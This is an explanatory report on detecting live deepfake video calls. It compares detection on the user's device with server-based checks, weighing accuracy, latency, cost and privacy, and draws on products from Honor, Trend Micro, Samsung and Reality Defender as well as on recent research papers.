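# Detecting deepfakes on the user's own device during live video calls: accuracy, speed and privacy

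## Live face swaps and how a detector examines a call

A live deepfake is a face or voice that software synthesises during a call and sends in place of the real one. On video it is often a face swap, in which the software replaces the caller's features with another person's in every frame. A detector is a program that scores how likely a frame or clip is to be synthetic. Engineers call detection on-device or client-side when it runs entirely on the user's phone, computer or headset. These devices have little computing power to spare during a call, so designers usually build the detector as a small convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned filters over an image to find local patterns.

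The best-known fraud by deepfake video call hit Arup, a British engineering and design firm, in January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office joined a call with what appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that he put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters 200 million Hong Kong dollars, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the UK head office. A police officer quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024) said that every participant except the victim was an impersonation and that the fraudsters had worked from video and audio on YouTube.

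The call was probably not live, though. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written reply to the Legislative Council, describes a case with the same date and the same loss, without naming the firm. Police believed that the fraudsters had made the whole meeting in advance. Nobody on the screen answered the employee. The fake officer gave his instruction, ended the meeting under a pretext and continued by instant message. Some researchers still cite the case as a real-time deepfake, including Xie and Luo (2024) in *Shaking the Fake*. The difference matters for defences that make a request of the caller, because a recording cannot react to it. Either way, a detector on the employee's laptop would have received a stream of ordinary video.

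### What live tools can do in 2026

Live swaps now run on a gaming laptop. For 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, published in May 2026, a reporter obtained Haotian AI, a program marketed to scammers, and talked on Microsoft Teams to a man whose face had been swapped for the reporter's. The swap held when the man pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin. This is only one demonstration, but it suggests that visible glitches are an unreliable way to spot a swap. In 2024, Hong Kong's police were still advising people to ask a doubtful caller to turn their head, and to watch the picture for oddities. The price isn't much of an obstacle either. Chinese press reports from February 2025, summarised in the OECD's *Emerging AI Deepfake Risks and Countermeasures*, put the price of a celebrity's face for live calls at 1,280 yuan, roughly $175.

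Such tools were uncommon until recently. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swap tools collected by April 2025. Five offered genuine real-time swaps, and three of those could feed the result into another program as if it came from a camera. None could clone a voice, so a fraudster needed separate software for that. The count is based on the tools' own documentation and predates the Haotian test by a year, so it probably understates what is on sale now.

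Live face swappers still have difficulty combining speed with quality. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, timed several swappers on one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. InSwapper, a widely used model, produced 28.6 frames per second with a delay of 0.05 seconds. Such fast swappers mostly process each frame separately, which can make the face flicker. Luo and colleagues' own system stays closer to the lighting and expression of the original video and reaches 21 frames per second. But it generates frames in chunks and lags by 1.8 seconds, which a listener would notice in conversation.

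A face swap needs a person in front of the camera, but the commercial service described in *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026) does not. Its model, which has about 57 billion parameters, animates a single picture into a character that listens and talks, at 24 frames per second in the user's browser. The character takes a median of 2.1 seconds to reply. Each session occupies four H100s, processors that cost far more than a gaming laptop.

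Some fraudsters use real footage instead of deepfakes. *Don't Trust a Familiar Face in a Video Call Scam* (David, 2026) summarises an FBI alert about a North Korean scheme in which scammers play secretly recorded webcam clips of earlier victims in fake Zoom and Teams meetings, then persuade the target to install malware. Because the faces are real, a detector of synthetic faces would correctly pass them, and the target would still lose money.

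### From the caller's camera to the receiver's screen

According to Xie and Luo, face-swap software takes each frame from an ordinary camera, finds the caller's face, locates several dozen landmarks on it, generates the impersonated person's face in the same position, and then blends that face into the original frame. The hair, neck and background usually remain real.

The call app expects a camera, so the altered frames then reach it through a virtual camera, a program that registers with the operating system as a physical device and passes on whatever frames it receives. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, studied this route in browser-based identity checks, where virtual cameras work the same way. They could identify OBS Studio, SplitCam and ManyCam, all everyday streaming tools, in several hundred of 2,812 attack sessions. In most of the rest,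 the camera's label was missing or disguised, sometimes as "front" or "back".

Virtual cameras can also be recognized by how quickly they change resolution. A physical camera usually needs a moment because its hardware has to respond, while a virtual one often changes almost at once. But this can be checked only on the caller's device, and the receiver has no access to that device, only to the pictures and sound it sends.

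Before sending the pictures, the call app compresses them with a video codec. The codec divides each frame into blocks, stores many blocks only as differences from an earlier frame, and rounds off fine detail until the stream fits the available bandwidth. On a poor connection, the codec rounds more coarsely or the app lowers the resolution. The receiver's app decodes the stream and displays it on the screen.

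A detector on the receiver's side can therefore examine only decoded, compressed frames, not the swap software's own output. Compression removes some of the faint marks that a swap leaves, and it adds blur and block edges to genuine faces too. The World Economic Forum notes that compression can make seams and flicker more visible. However, in the tests reported in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (Aliyev and Rustamov, 2026), heavier compression lowered three detectors' AUC by 13 to 22 points. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item.

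### One frame through the detector

The detector needs only some of the pixels in a decoded frame, which might measure 1280 by 720, and only some of the frames. The system in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) uses about 15 frames a second, half of what a typical call shows.

A separate small network first finds the face and returns a box around it, say 300 pixels wide and 400 high. The software then enlarges the box. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses a factor of 1.3, which gives 390 by 520. Without this margin, the crop would cut off the seam between the false face and the real head, which lies near the edge of the face.

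The software then resizes the crop. Many detectors expect an input of 224 by 224 pixels, which *Adaptive Gated Deepfake Detection for Low-Resolution and Resource-Constrained Environments* (2026) calls a standard size. *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (2026) avoids distorting the face by shrinking the crop until its longer side fits and filling the rest with black. The 390 by 520 crop becomes 168 by 224, with 56 columns of black to make up the width. Each remaining pixel replaces about five in the decoded frame, so some detail that survived the codec is lost. If the face is small, as in a meeting with twenty participants, the software must enlarge the crop instead, which adds no information.

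Other systems also align the face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* describes a system that filters the landmarks to steady them from frame to frame, which keeps the crop from shaking, and then uses them to bring every face to one standard position.

The CNN turns the crop into a score, usually from 0 (genuine) to 1 (fake). Developers usually start with a backbone, a general-purpose image network, and retrain it on genuine and fake faces. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses two common backbones: Xception, a frequent baseline, and MobileNetV3-Small, designed for phones. In that paper, retraining starts with the final layer alone and then extends to the whole network.

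A single frame is weak evidence, because a blink, a blurred turn of the head or a lost packet can raise its score. Many systems therefore average scores over a sliding window. If five successive scores are 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, their mean is 0.34, and with a threshold of 0.5 the user sees no warning. Averaging works well against brief errors but not against an error that every frame shares, such as bad lighting that makes a genuine face look artificial for the whole call. It can also hide a fake whose flaws show for only a fraction of a second, so some designers add a second rule. The system in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* averages one detector's scores over windows, but it also flags the session permanently after a single artifact that it scores with high confidence.

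### What a convolution computes

A filter might be a three-by-three grid of weights, with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. The network lays it over a patch of nine pixels, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the weight on top of it and adds the nine products. On a cheek where brightness rises from 100 to 102 to 104 across the patch, each row gives 4 and the total is 12. Where a pasted face meets the real jaw and brightness across the patch is 100, 100 and then 130, each row gives 30 and the total is 90. The network repeats this across the image to map where brightness rises from left to right and how sharply.

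This filter responds to any vertical edge, including the rim of a pair of glasses. Later layers distinguish a seam from a rim by applying further filters to the maps from earlier layers, which makes them respond to larger and more specific arrangements. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until fakes score high and genuine faces score low. The network will use whatever separates the two groups in its training data, even if a person would not recognise it as a trace of forgery.

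Blending is likely to leave edges and slight mismatches of colour where the new face joins the head. In a small trial on 50 clips, the detector in *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) mostly flagged regions around the mouth and jawline, where blending often goes wrong. The networks that generate the face can also affect texture, leaving irregular patches on the skin or a faint pattern of their own. *Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* (2026) brings out such patterns by giving its network a second copy of each frame, filtered to emphasise fine detail.

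Flicker exists only between frames, so a CNN that receives one frame at a time cannot detect it, even if its scores are averaged afterwards. The detector has to process several frames together. A general video model in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* processes eight at a time, using small filters that slide along the time axis as well as across the picture. This requires more computation and keeps more frames in memory.

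### How engineers measure a detector

Suppose a detector scores four genuine clips at 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and four fakes at 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The fake scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one fake and one genuine clip, so the AUC is 13/16, or 81%. Random guessing would average 50%, and a perfect detector would score 100%.

The software needs a threshold score above which it warns the user. At 0.5, it catches three of the four fakes but also flags the genuine clip that scored 0.60. The false positive rate, the share of genuine items that a detector flags as fake, is then 25%. At 0.65, the false positive rate drops to zero, but the software catches only two fakes. The AUC is 81% in both cases because it depends on how the clips are ranked, not on the threshold. A paper that reports only AUC therefore doesn't show how often a user would see a false warning.

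Engineers measure a network's size in parameters, the numbers it learns and stores, and its computation in MACs, each of which is one multiplication and one addition. A network that takes little memory can still need a lot of computation. For example, a first layer with 16 filters of three by three weights, each with a separate set for red, green and blue, has only 3 × 3 × 3 × 16 = 432 weights to store. If the layer moves its filters two pixels at a time over a 224 by 224 crop, it applies them at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions, which takes about 5.4 million MACs for every frame.

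A call involves two kinds of latency. Frame latency is the time from input to result for one frame. *DeFakeQ* (2026) reports an average of 25 milliseconds on an Android phone, which fits within the 67 milliseconds between frames at 15 frames a second if the other steps and the call itself leave enough processing time. Time to alert is the time until the user sees a warning. A detector that averages over 30 frames at that rate needs about two seconds of video before its first full verdict, however fast it processes each frame.

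*Stop My Dancing!* reports the accuracy, speed and memory use of a small detector cut down from a larger one. The small version has an AUC of 75.6% and a false positive rate of 6.7%, which means it wrongly flags about one genuine item in 15. It takes 2.0 milliseconds per frame and uses 164 megabytes of memory, compared with 7.6 milliseconds and 1.6 gigabytes for the full version. The paper proposes using the small version as a first filter ahead of the full one.

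### Where the check can happen

The steps above can run on the receiver's device, as they do in *DeFakeQ* and in a feature that the phone manufacturer Honor announced for 2025. The device already has the decoded frames and needs only enough time and energy to run the detection network.

Detectors can also run on a server, which receives all or part of the video and sends back a verdict. A server can run much larger networks. The model for videos of people in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* has about 1.45 billion parameters, which take up about 5.8 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each.

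A detector can also prompt the caller for a response that should be hard to fake. In Xie and Luo's method, the call app makes the caller's phone vibrate in a chosen pattern, which slightly blurs the camera's picture, and then tests whether the blur on the face follows that pattern. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* has the caller perform randomly chosen gestures within a time limit while two ordinary detectors score the same frames.

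## The case for detection on the user's device

A detector that runs on the receiver's device needs no second connection, no help from the call platform and no one else's computer. Phone makers have an interest in this argument. When Honor (2024) presented its deepfake check at a trade fair in Shanghai, its chief executive, George Zhao, complained that much of the industry had concentrated on the cloud. He argued that AI on the phone "is uniquely positioned to deliver services that are tailored to us".

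Advocates usually begin with privacy. In CX Network's *Can Honor's deepfake detection restore customer trust in AI?*, Thomas Bai, an AI product expert at Honor, describes the check as "completely running on-device, so you don't need to worry about privacy". Checking a face on a server requires uploading it, and in nearly every call the face belongs to a genuine person who never agreed to that. A server that collects faces from many people's calls is also a more rewarding target for thieves than one phone. Security MEA's *HONOR Protecting Users from Fraud with AI Deepfake Detection Technology* makes a similar point about malware and breaches in cloud AI. Local processing still carries some legal and technical risks, but it avoids putting a copy of the face on someone else's computer.

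The main advantage of running the detector on the user's device is that it avoids uploading video to a server. Uncompressed face crops of 224 by 224 pixels, sent 15 times a second, take about 18 megabits per second, several times what a call normally uses. Compressing them again would shrink the upload but remove more of the faint marks that the detector needs. Speed matters less, because a round trip to a server might take a tenth of a second, which makes little difference if the detector averages its scores over two seconds of video. Being able to work offline also adds little, since a video call needs a connection anyway.

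Running detection on the user's device saves the developer the cost of servers. If a server needs 10 milliseconds of a graphics processor's time for each frame, and the processor rents for $2 an hour, a minute of video at 15 frames a second takes nine seconds of processing and costs half a cent. For a million users who each spend 20 minutes a day on video calls, the bill is $100,000 a day. The developer could sample fewer frames, but the bill would still grow with every minute of calling. When detection runs on a phone, the developer pays nothing for an extra minute, though it uses some of the user's battery. Honor charges no additional fee for its check, as Maulana notes in *HONOR Magic7 Pro Has A Couple of Interesting Upgrades Up Its Sleeve*, although the user has to buy an expensive phone to get it.

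A detector on the device can also work without the cooperation of the company that runs the call, so users don't have to wait for each platform to build its own. Honor's detector covers WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and WeChat, according to The Star's *Honor's upcoming Magic7 Pro smartphone boasts deepfake detection for video calls* (2024), and Honor owns none of them. But in a footnote on its international product page, Honor restricts the feature to selected apps and warns that updates to those apps may affect it.

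### Calls that a server cannot read

The strongest argument for detection on the user's device is that a detector on the platform's server cannot examine video from end-to-end encrypted calls. In an ordinary encrypted call, each device encrypts its video for the server, which can decrypt it, process it and encrypt it again for the other side. In an end-to-end encrypted call, such as one on WhatsApp or Signal, only the callers' devices hold the keys, so the server passes on video it cannot decrypt.

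In an end-to-end encrypted video call, only the two callers' devices can decrypt the video. If the call is a fraud, the fraudster controls one of them, so the frames to be checked must come from the receiver's device. That device could send decrypted frames to a separate detection server, but a third party would then see a call that the encryption was meant to keep between two people. If the platform instead built a detector into its own app, that would still be on-device detection.

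This argument doesn't apply to the many business meetings that run through servers able to decrypt the video, often because the platform offers recording or captions on the server. For these meetings, a company can choose between detection on the server and on the device based on cost and accuracy. On a WhatsApp call from someone who appears to be a relative in trouble, a server can help detect a deepfake only if the user gives up some of the call's secrecy.

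### Honor's check for swapped faces

Honor has the best-documented feature of this kind on a phone. According to Honor's *AI Face-Swapping Scam Protection, Ensuring Safety During Video Calls*, the user first makes sure that a switch in the security settings is on. When a video call begins, the phone displays a notification, and the user taps "Start detection" and waits for the result. At a demonstration, Maulana saw both a message that there was no risk of a face swap and a red notification when there was a risk. The warning is cautious. The version quoted in TechRadar's *Worried about deepfakes?* says only that the other person "could be using AI".

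According to Honor's press release on ITWeb, *HONOR's AI Deepfake Detection technology set for global roll-out in April 2025*, the software looks for flaws in individual pixels, traces of compositing at the border of the face, breaks in continuity between frames, and a poor match between the face and the ears or hair. These signs correspond closely to the weak points of a face swap. They would be less useful against a fully synthetic caller, whose face and hair come from the same model and have no seam between them.

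The company has since extended the feature. Kamel (2025), in *HONOR Magic8 Pro To Get New AI Voice Cloning Detection Tool*, reported that the version on the newer Magic8 Pro can monitor up to eight participants in a group call. This would be relevant to a fraud like the one at Arup, which involved several fake colleagues. An update planned for late December 2025 was to add a separate check for cloned voices.

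Honor's figures for speed vary. The company said three seconds in June 2024, while CX Network gives six for the Magic7 Pro. Both figures presumably measure the time until the user is alerted, which must include some time for collecting video. Sina's *MagicOS10 AI反诈防护* (2026), a promotional post about Honor's current phone software under the name of the company's fan club, gives a much shorter figure of half a second for a pop-up and a strong vibration. That figure seems to be measured from when the phone finds a risk, not from the start of the check.

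The same post describes protection that runs in the background and needs no setup, but Honor's English instructions have the user start each check. The feature may have changed with the new software, or the Chinese version may differ from the one sold abroad. The difference matters because users who have to start the check themselves will do so if they already doubt the caller, but probably won't if the fake has convinced them. Which calls are checked also affects how many of the warnings are false.

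#### On the phone, or also in the cloud?

Bai's statement that the whole process runs on the phone has some support. Honor's international product page advertises face-swap identification "on the device with one-click". The page's footnotes list a network connection as a requirement for translation, another AI feature, but not for deepfake detection. Absolute Geeks' *HONOR launches on-device deepfake detection in Middle East with Magic7 Pro* also describes a system that runs entirely on the device. Maulana adds that the phone uploads no data from the check, but he infers this from the feature running on the device and did not measure it.

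Honor's entry for a design award conflicts with all of this. iF Design's *AI Face Swap Detection* (2025) describes the Magic7 series as using "phone-end and cloud" detection in video calls and some live streams. The entry names Honor as the company behind the design, so the description is hard to dismiss as a reporter's mistake. Biometric Update's *Honor introduces AI-based deepfake detection at the MWC Shanghai 2024* also calls the software cloud-based, but it is weaker evidence because the article closely follows Honor's announcement and may misread a muddled phrase in it about avoiding the risks of "cloud-based" deepfake technology.

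The two accounts could both be true. The award entry gives Asia as the target region and mentions live streams, which Honor's English instructions leave out. Perhaps the cloud handles only the streams, or only phones sold in China use it. Honor hasn't publicly confirmed either explanation. Its *Privacy* page says where several other features, such as text recognition and face unlocking, process their data, but doesn't cover this one. To find out, an outsider would have to record the phone's traffic during a check and look for data going anywhere other than the call platform, because switching off the network would end the call. Without that test, the international phones probably process calls locally, but the question is open for the Chinese ones.

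#### How well it works

The only accuracy figure, over 98%, comes from the fan-club post. The post doesn't name a test set or give separate figures for swapped faces, altered voices and scam scripts, all of which the software is supposed to recognise. It also gives no false positive rate, which matters because a detector could reach 98% on a set made up mostly of fakes and still flag many genuine callers.

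Maulana offers more concrete evidence from a demonstration. He watched several people of different ethnicities appear on a call, first as themselves and then with a deepfake applied, and the phone identified every case correctly within a few seconds. This shows the feature works on at least one face swapper under favourable conditions. But a demonstration has few callers and probably a good connection, and he does not name the swapping software. BGR's *New Android Flagship Puts AI In The Spotlight*, which covers the Magic8 Pro, says it is unclear how well the face and voice checks will work. That is still fair, since neither Honor nor its reviewers have published a test with a known set of fakes.

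### Security software for phones and computers

Honor writes its phones' system software, so it can give its detector access to the screen. A security company such as Trend Micro has to work within the rules of another company's operating system. Trend Micro offers its Deepfake Detector to organisations that manage their employees' iPhones and iPads. Apple isolates apps from each other, so the detector cannot read the video in a call app directly. Instead, the employee opens Trend Micro's app during the call, taps "Start detection", starts an iOS screen broadcast, which passes the screen's contents to the app, and returns to the call. The broadcast stops automatically after three minutes.

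Trend Micro's detector examines mainly the face. The company's documentation mentions unnatural blinking, unusual symmetry, and mismatches between the picture and the sound. If the software finds an anomaly, it gives the employee instructions and logs the detection. The documentation gives no accuracy figure, refers to no independent test and does not specify where the analysis takes place. A requirement of 4 gigabytes of available memory suggests that at least part of the analysis runs on the device. The location matters because a screen broadcast can include anything else on the screen, such as an incoming message.

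On computers, security firms have built such tools for the neural processing unit (NPU), the part of a chip designed to run neural networks with little energy. McAfee introduced its Deepfake Detector in August 2024 on Lenovo laptops with NPUs. It processes the sound of videos on the laptop and warns of synthetic speech, but it does not check faces. McAfee itself put the accuracy at over 90% when it previewed the technology that January. Checking the sound of online videos is easier than checking a call, because a late warning usually does less harm when the user is only watching a video.

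### Samsung's unannounced voice alerts

Samsung seems to be preparing a deepfake check for calls in other companies' apps, but for voices only. Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Samsung prepares Scam Detection and deepfake alerts for calls on WhatsApp*, found it in November in the code of One UI 9.5 Beta 1, a test version of Samsung's phone software. Samsung has not announced the feature and may never release it. The code suggests that South Korea would be the first market, and it includes separate parts for China.

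One list in the code includes 14 apps, among them WhatsApp, Signal, Telegram, Google Meet and WeChat. The phone would also check a shorter list that Samsung can change from its servers, so the final selection may be smaller. During a call, a notification would have buttons to start and stop checking for scams. The phone could then warn that the conversation resembles a known scam, that the voice belongs to a known scammer, or that AI has altered the voice.

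For the second warning, the phone compares the caller's voice with voiceprints from South Korea's National Forensic Service. A fraudster using a clone of a relative's voice would probably evade this check, because the voice on the call isn't the fraudster's own. The third warning covers this case, using technology from KT, a South Korean telephone company that has offered both voice checks for ordinary calls on Samsung's Galaxy phones since July 2025.

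The analysis would run on the phone, using models that Samsung's on-device AI service downloads beforehand. Siddiqui and AssembleDebug found no accuracy figure, and nobody outside Samsung can test the feature properly before its release. Even a good AI-voice check would miss a fraudster on a video call who uses a face-swap tool without separate voice software, because the voice would be real.

### A speech detector that fits in a browser

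None of these companies has published enough for an outsider to judge what its detector loses by running locally. A browser plug-in that detects fake audio is better documented, in *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge*. Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) built it for journalists and fact-checkers, who may receive a recording from a source whose identity they must protect. Commercial detection services ask the user to upload the file, which puts a copy of the source's voice on a company's server before the journalist knows whether the recording is genuine. The plug-in runs the whole check in Chrome and transmits nothing.

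The researchers started with a version of Wav2Vec2, a speech model with about 310 million parameters. Its developers had trained it on recordings in many languages by hiding parts of the audio and having the model predict them. Most of its parameters are in 24 layers, which process the sound one after another. Each layer produces its own description of the recording, and any of these can serve as the input to a detector.

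Pascu and colleagues tested each layer of the speech model separately. They left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier, which multiplies each number in a layer's description by a weight and adds up the results. They trained the classifier on one collection of real and fake speech and tested it on six others. This is a cross-dataset test, because the test fakes come from sources that the detector did not see in training. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine recordings. At an equal error rate of 10%, it misses one fake in ten and flags one genuine recording in ten.

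With all 24 layers, the average error on the six collections was 16.9%. With only the first seven, the error fell by half to 8.4%, and the model shrank by two thirds to 101 million parameters. Earlier research cited in the paper had found that the lower and middle layers keep the fine distortions that speech synthesis leaves behind, which probably explains the improvement. With only the first layer, however, the error was 35.2%.

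The 8.4% error rate is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers chose the seventh layer for its performance on the same six collections they used to report the result. The sixth and eighth layers had errors of 10.4% and 11.6%. Both are still well below the full model's error, so cutting the model does seem to help. The lead over AASIST, a rival detector with about 317 million parameters and an error of 11.3%, is less certain. Results also varied widely with the source of the fakes, from 3.4% on one collection to 17.2% on another. The equal error rate is calculated with the ideal threshold for each collection, but a plug-in must use one threshold for everything the journalist gives it.

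The model had to be smaller to run in the browser at all. Google's store for Chrome extensions limits them to 2 gigabytes, which the researchers calculated allows about 181 million parameters. The plug-in can also use only one processor core, on which the full model took roughly nine seconds to analyse five seconds of audio. The shortened model took 3.4 seconds on a fast desktop processor and 4.2 seconds on an Intel i3, a chip for ordinary laptops. It used about 1 gigabyte of memory.

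The plug-in processes audio slightly faster than it plays, but it works only on stored files. It examines the first five seconds of a file and gives one verdict. A version adapted for live calls would have to collect five seconds of speech before it could start computing. On the Intel laptop, its first verdict would arrive a little over nine seconds after the caller began to speak, and continuous checking would keep one core busy for 84% of the call.

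## The case for using a server

The browser plug-in had to use a speech model cut to a third of its original size and run it on one processor core. A server has neither limit, so it can run several large models on the same frames and devote a whole graphics card to one suspicious caller.

Different fakes leave different traces, and a detector built for one kind can miss another, so it helps to run more than one. This is a stronger argument for a server than its capacity for larger models, which aren't always better, as the plug-in's results showed. Face X-ray, a well-known detector, looks for the border where software has blended a false face into a real picture. In *Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tested it on videos in which software had generated the entire person, which leaves no such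 border. Even after they retrained it on such videos, its AUC was only 54.3%, close to guessing. Their own detector, designed for these videos, reached 96.9%. A server can run both on every call, whereas a phone may have memory for only one.

Reality Defender, a New York company that sells deepfake detection to businesses, takes this approach. Tumurbat, in *Inside Our Live Demo*, explains that several models analyse each video and audio feed in parallel and the system combines their results into one confidence score. According to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender SDK enables developers to leverage Nvidia infrastructure*, the company runs its models on Nvidia's Dynamo-Triton, software that helps servers answer many requests quickly.

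A server also has more room than a phone to run another model, such as one that compares the picture with the sound. A fraudster who swaps a face with one program and changes the voice with another has to keep the two synchronized, and any drift between lips and speech is evidence that can't be found in either stream alone. A phone receives both streams too, and Trend Micro's app already looks for such mismatches. The system Tumurbat describes combines separate scores for picture and sound, which is simpler than checking whether the lips match the words.

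Servers have a clearer advantage in updates. When a new face-swap tool appears, the operator of a server can retrain the detector and replace it once for all later calls. A phone maker has to deliver the new model to millions of devices, some of them offline or out of support. Retraining can be quick. The Shanghai researchers tried their detector on 200 clips from two commercial generators that it had not seen in training, and it caught 81.94% of them. After further training on three labelled clips, about 80 frames in all, it caught 95.10%. These figures cover only fakes, so they don't show whether the retrained detector also flagged more genuine videos. The server's advantage also begins only after someone has noticed the new tool and obtained examples of its output.

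A server also keeps the model out of attackers' hands, while anyone can buy a phone and study the copy stored on it.

It is hard to tell how much these advantages help in a commercial product. Tumurbat's evidence is one staged Zoom interview with "Gary", a deepfake of one of her colleagues that the company made in less than ten minutes. The system flagged the deepfake within seconds, but Tumurbat gives no false positive rate.

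### How meeting plug-ins obtain the video

Reality Defender's plug-in for Microsoft Teams, RealMeeting, sends a bot into the meeting. According to Essig's *User Guide*, the host opens the app from the meeting's menu, and the bot joins as a visible participant, like an automatic note-taker. It captures a short segment of video and sound from one participant at a time, in the order they joined. Essig recommends at least five to ten seconds with the face visible. Within a few seconds, a side panel that only the host can see labels the person "authentic" or "manipulated" and gives a confidence score.

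These are spot checks. At ten seconds each, the bot would need 80 seconds to capture eight people, and it can spend another 30 to 60 seconds on anyone whose camera and microphone are both off. After everyone has been scanned once, the host has to request any further scans. A result of "authentic" applies only to a few seconds, often near the start of the call. If the bot flags someone, Essig advises a second scan, which can help rule out problems with the lighting, camera or network. Matt Moynahan, head of the rival firm GetReal Security, argues for continuous checks of face and voice instead. Biometric Update's *GetReal Security broadens its real-time deepfake umbrella to Teams and Webex* reports that his company's product now covers both platforms.

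Since April 2026, Zoom's Realtime Media Streams service has let an app receive one chosen participant's video without a bot, even while someone else is speaking. Zoom has published a sample app that sends this video to the developer's server, cuts it into two-second clips of ten frames each, and passes each clip to a detection model. Another model receives the same person's audio in four-second pieces. Zoom took both models from a public collection and did not validate their accuracy, so the sample shows how to handle the video but not how well the detection works.

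With a bot or Zoom's service, the video presumably travels from the platform's servers to the detector, so the host's device uploads nothing extra. But the platform has to admit the bot or release the stream. Neither method works on an end-to-end encrypted call unless the callers let another company's software into the call.

It is less clear whether the video is kept afterwards. Essig states that RealMeeting stores no recordings, voiceprints, transcripts or personal data. But Reality Defender's *Spot deepfakes in live meetings before they influence a decision* says that administrators can turn on deletion of samples after analysis, which implies that the service otherwise keeps them. Tumurbat mentions playback options in the reports available to security teams after a Zoom meeting. Reality Defender's *Zoom Deepfake Detection App Installation Guide* asks users to enable Zoom's setting for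 recording to computer files, perhaps because Zoom treats access to the raw video as a form of recording. These accounts may describe different products, or the same product at different times.

A company that wants nothing kept should check the deletion setting, which the other people in the meeting can't do. They accept Teams' general notice about recording or monitoring when they join, and RealMeeting does not separately ask for their consent.

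### Samsung's partnership with Reality Defender

Matei (2026), in *Samsung partners with New York-based AI company to combat deepfake fraud*, reported on October 15 that Samsung and Reality Defender were working together to help business users of Galaxy phones spot deepfakes. This could extend Reality Defender's detection to calls that no bot can join, because Samsung, like Honor, controls its phones' system software.

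Neither company appears to have said publicly whether the detector will run on the phone or on a server. Reality Defender's meeting products send video to its detection system, so doing the same would be the quickest way to bring them to a phone. Castellanos, who works for Samsung Next, an investment arm of Samsung, praises the company's "flexible deployment options" in *Why We Invested in Reality Defender*. The phrase could include a model on the phone, but sellers of business software often use it for a choice between their servers and the customer's.

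Samsung is certainly preparing some detection that runs on the phone, since Siddiqui and AssembleDebug found unannounced voice alerts in its test software that work this way. But the alerts seem to be separate from the partnership, which seems somewhat more likely to use a server or a mixture of server and phone.

### Screening on the phone and confirming on a server

In a shared design, a small model on the phone scores every clip of the call. The phone sends only the clips that score above a threshold to a server, where a large model makes the final decision. The server therefore receives only part of the call, and the phone doesn't have to run the large model.

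The small and full detectors in *Stop My Dancing!* could divide the work this way. The detector, called MoDA, was designed for videos of bodies in motion, not for calls. The software that makes these videos takes a portrait and a recorded sequence of movements, often a dance, and generates a video of the person performing it. When an arm moves, it uncovers clothing and background that the portrait doesn't show, and the software has to fill them in. The filled-in areas contain irregular fine detail, mostly along the edges of moving parts.

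To find these areas, the full version compares each frame, position by position, with the copy filtered for fine detail, gives more weight to the areas that look most revealing, and combines coarse and fine views of the frame. The mobile version keeps both inputs but cuts off each of the two Xception backbones after its third stage. Instead of making the elaborate comparison, it merges the results directly after each stage and then uses a small classifier.

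| | Full MoDA | Mobile version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 96.9% | 75.6% |
| False positive rate | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Memory | 1.6 GB | 164 MB |
| Time per frame | 7.6 ms | 2.0 ms |

The researchers measured both times on an RTX 6000 Ada, a professional graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. They chose it to represent the servers a platform would use to screen uploaded videos, and they give no timing for a phone.

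The loss of accuracy is large, and the test was easy for both versions because the fakes came from generators used in training. When the researchers tested the full version on fakes from other generators, its AUC fell to 79.3%. They report no such figure for the mobile version.

#### How many fakes would reach the server

The most important number for a screening model is the share of fakes it sends to the server, because the server never examines the rest. The researchers don't report this share for the mobile version, but their other figures put an upper limit on it. Every fake above the threshold outscores the 93.3% of genuine items below it, so if the model sends a share *t* of the fakes to the server, its AUC must be at least 0.933 × *t*. Since the AUC is 0.756, *t* can't be more than 81%.

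The true share is probably much lower. If the scores of genuine and fake items follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 75.6% and a false positive rate of 6.7% catches only about 30% of fakes. The phone and server together would then miss at least 70%, however good the server's model was.

A lower threshold on the phone would send more fakes to the server. On the same assumption, to send 90% of fakes, the mobile version would also have to send 62% of genuine clips, which would give up most of the privacy that screening was meant to preserve. A screening model with the full version's AUC would need to send only 9% of genuine clips. These numbers are rough, because real scores rarely follow neat curves and the researchers did not test the two versions as a pair. Still, the mobile version's AUC of 75.6% looks too low for a useful first filter.

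The shared design is better at preventing false alarms. The user sees a warning only if both models flag the clip, so the pair's false positive rate can't exceed the server model's rate of 2.3%.

#### Would the results apply to calls?

The full version of MoDA caught 96.3% of 50 clips that the researchers generated from the movements of speakers in TED talks, so it does not depend on dancing. It did worse on 1,200 clips collected from the internet, with an accuracy of 78.1%. The errors were concentrated in clips with little movement, a small figure or heavy compression. A caller in a large meeting who sits nearly still on a poor connection meets all three conditions. The researchers also found that motion blur in genuine videos can resemble the marks MoDA uses to detect fakes.

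A face swap is a different kind of fake, without invented areas around moving limbs. The study is better evidence of how much accuracy a detector can lose when its developers shrink it than of how well either version would work on a video call.

### What the phone would have to upload

If the phone itself sends frames to a server, for example from a WhatsApp call, it needs extra upload capacity. If the incoming video takes 1.5 megabits per second, a plausible rate for a 720-line picture, forwarding all of it during a 20-minute (1,200-second) call takes 1.5 × 1,200 ÷ 8 = 225 megabytes, in addition to the user's own outgoing video.

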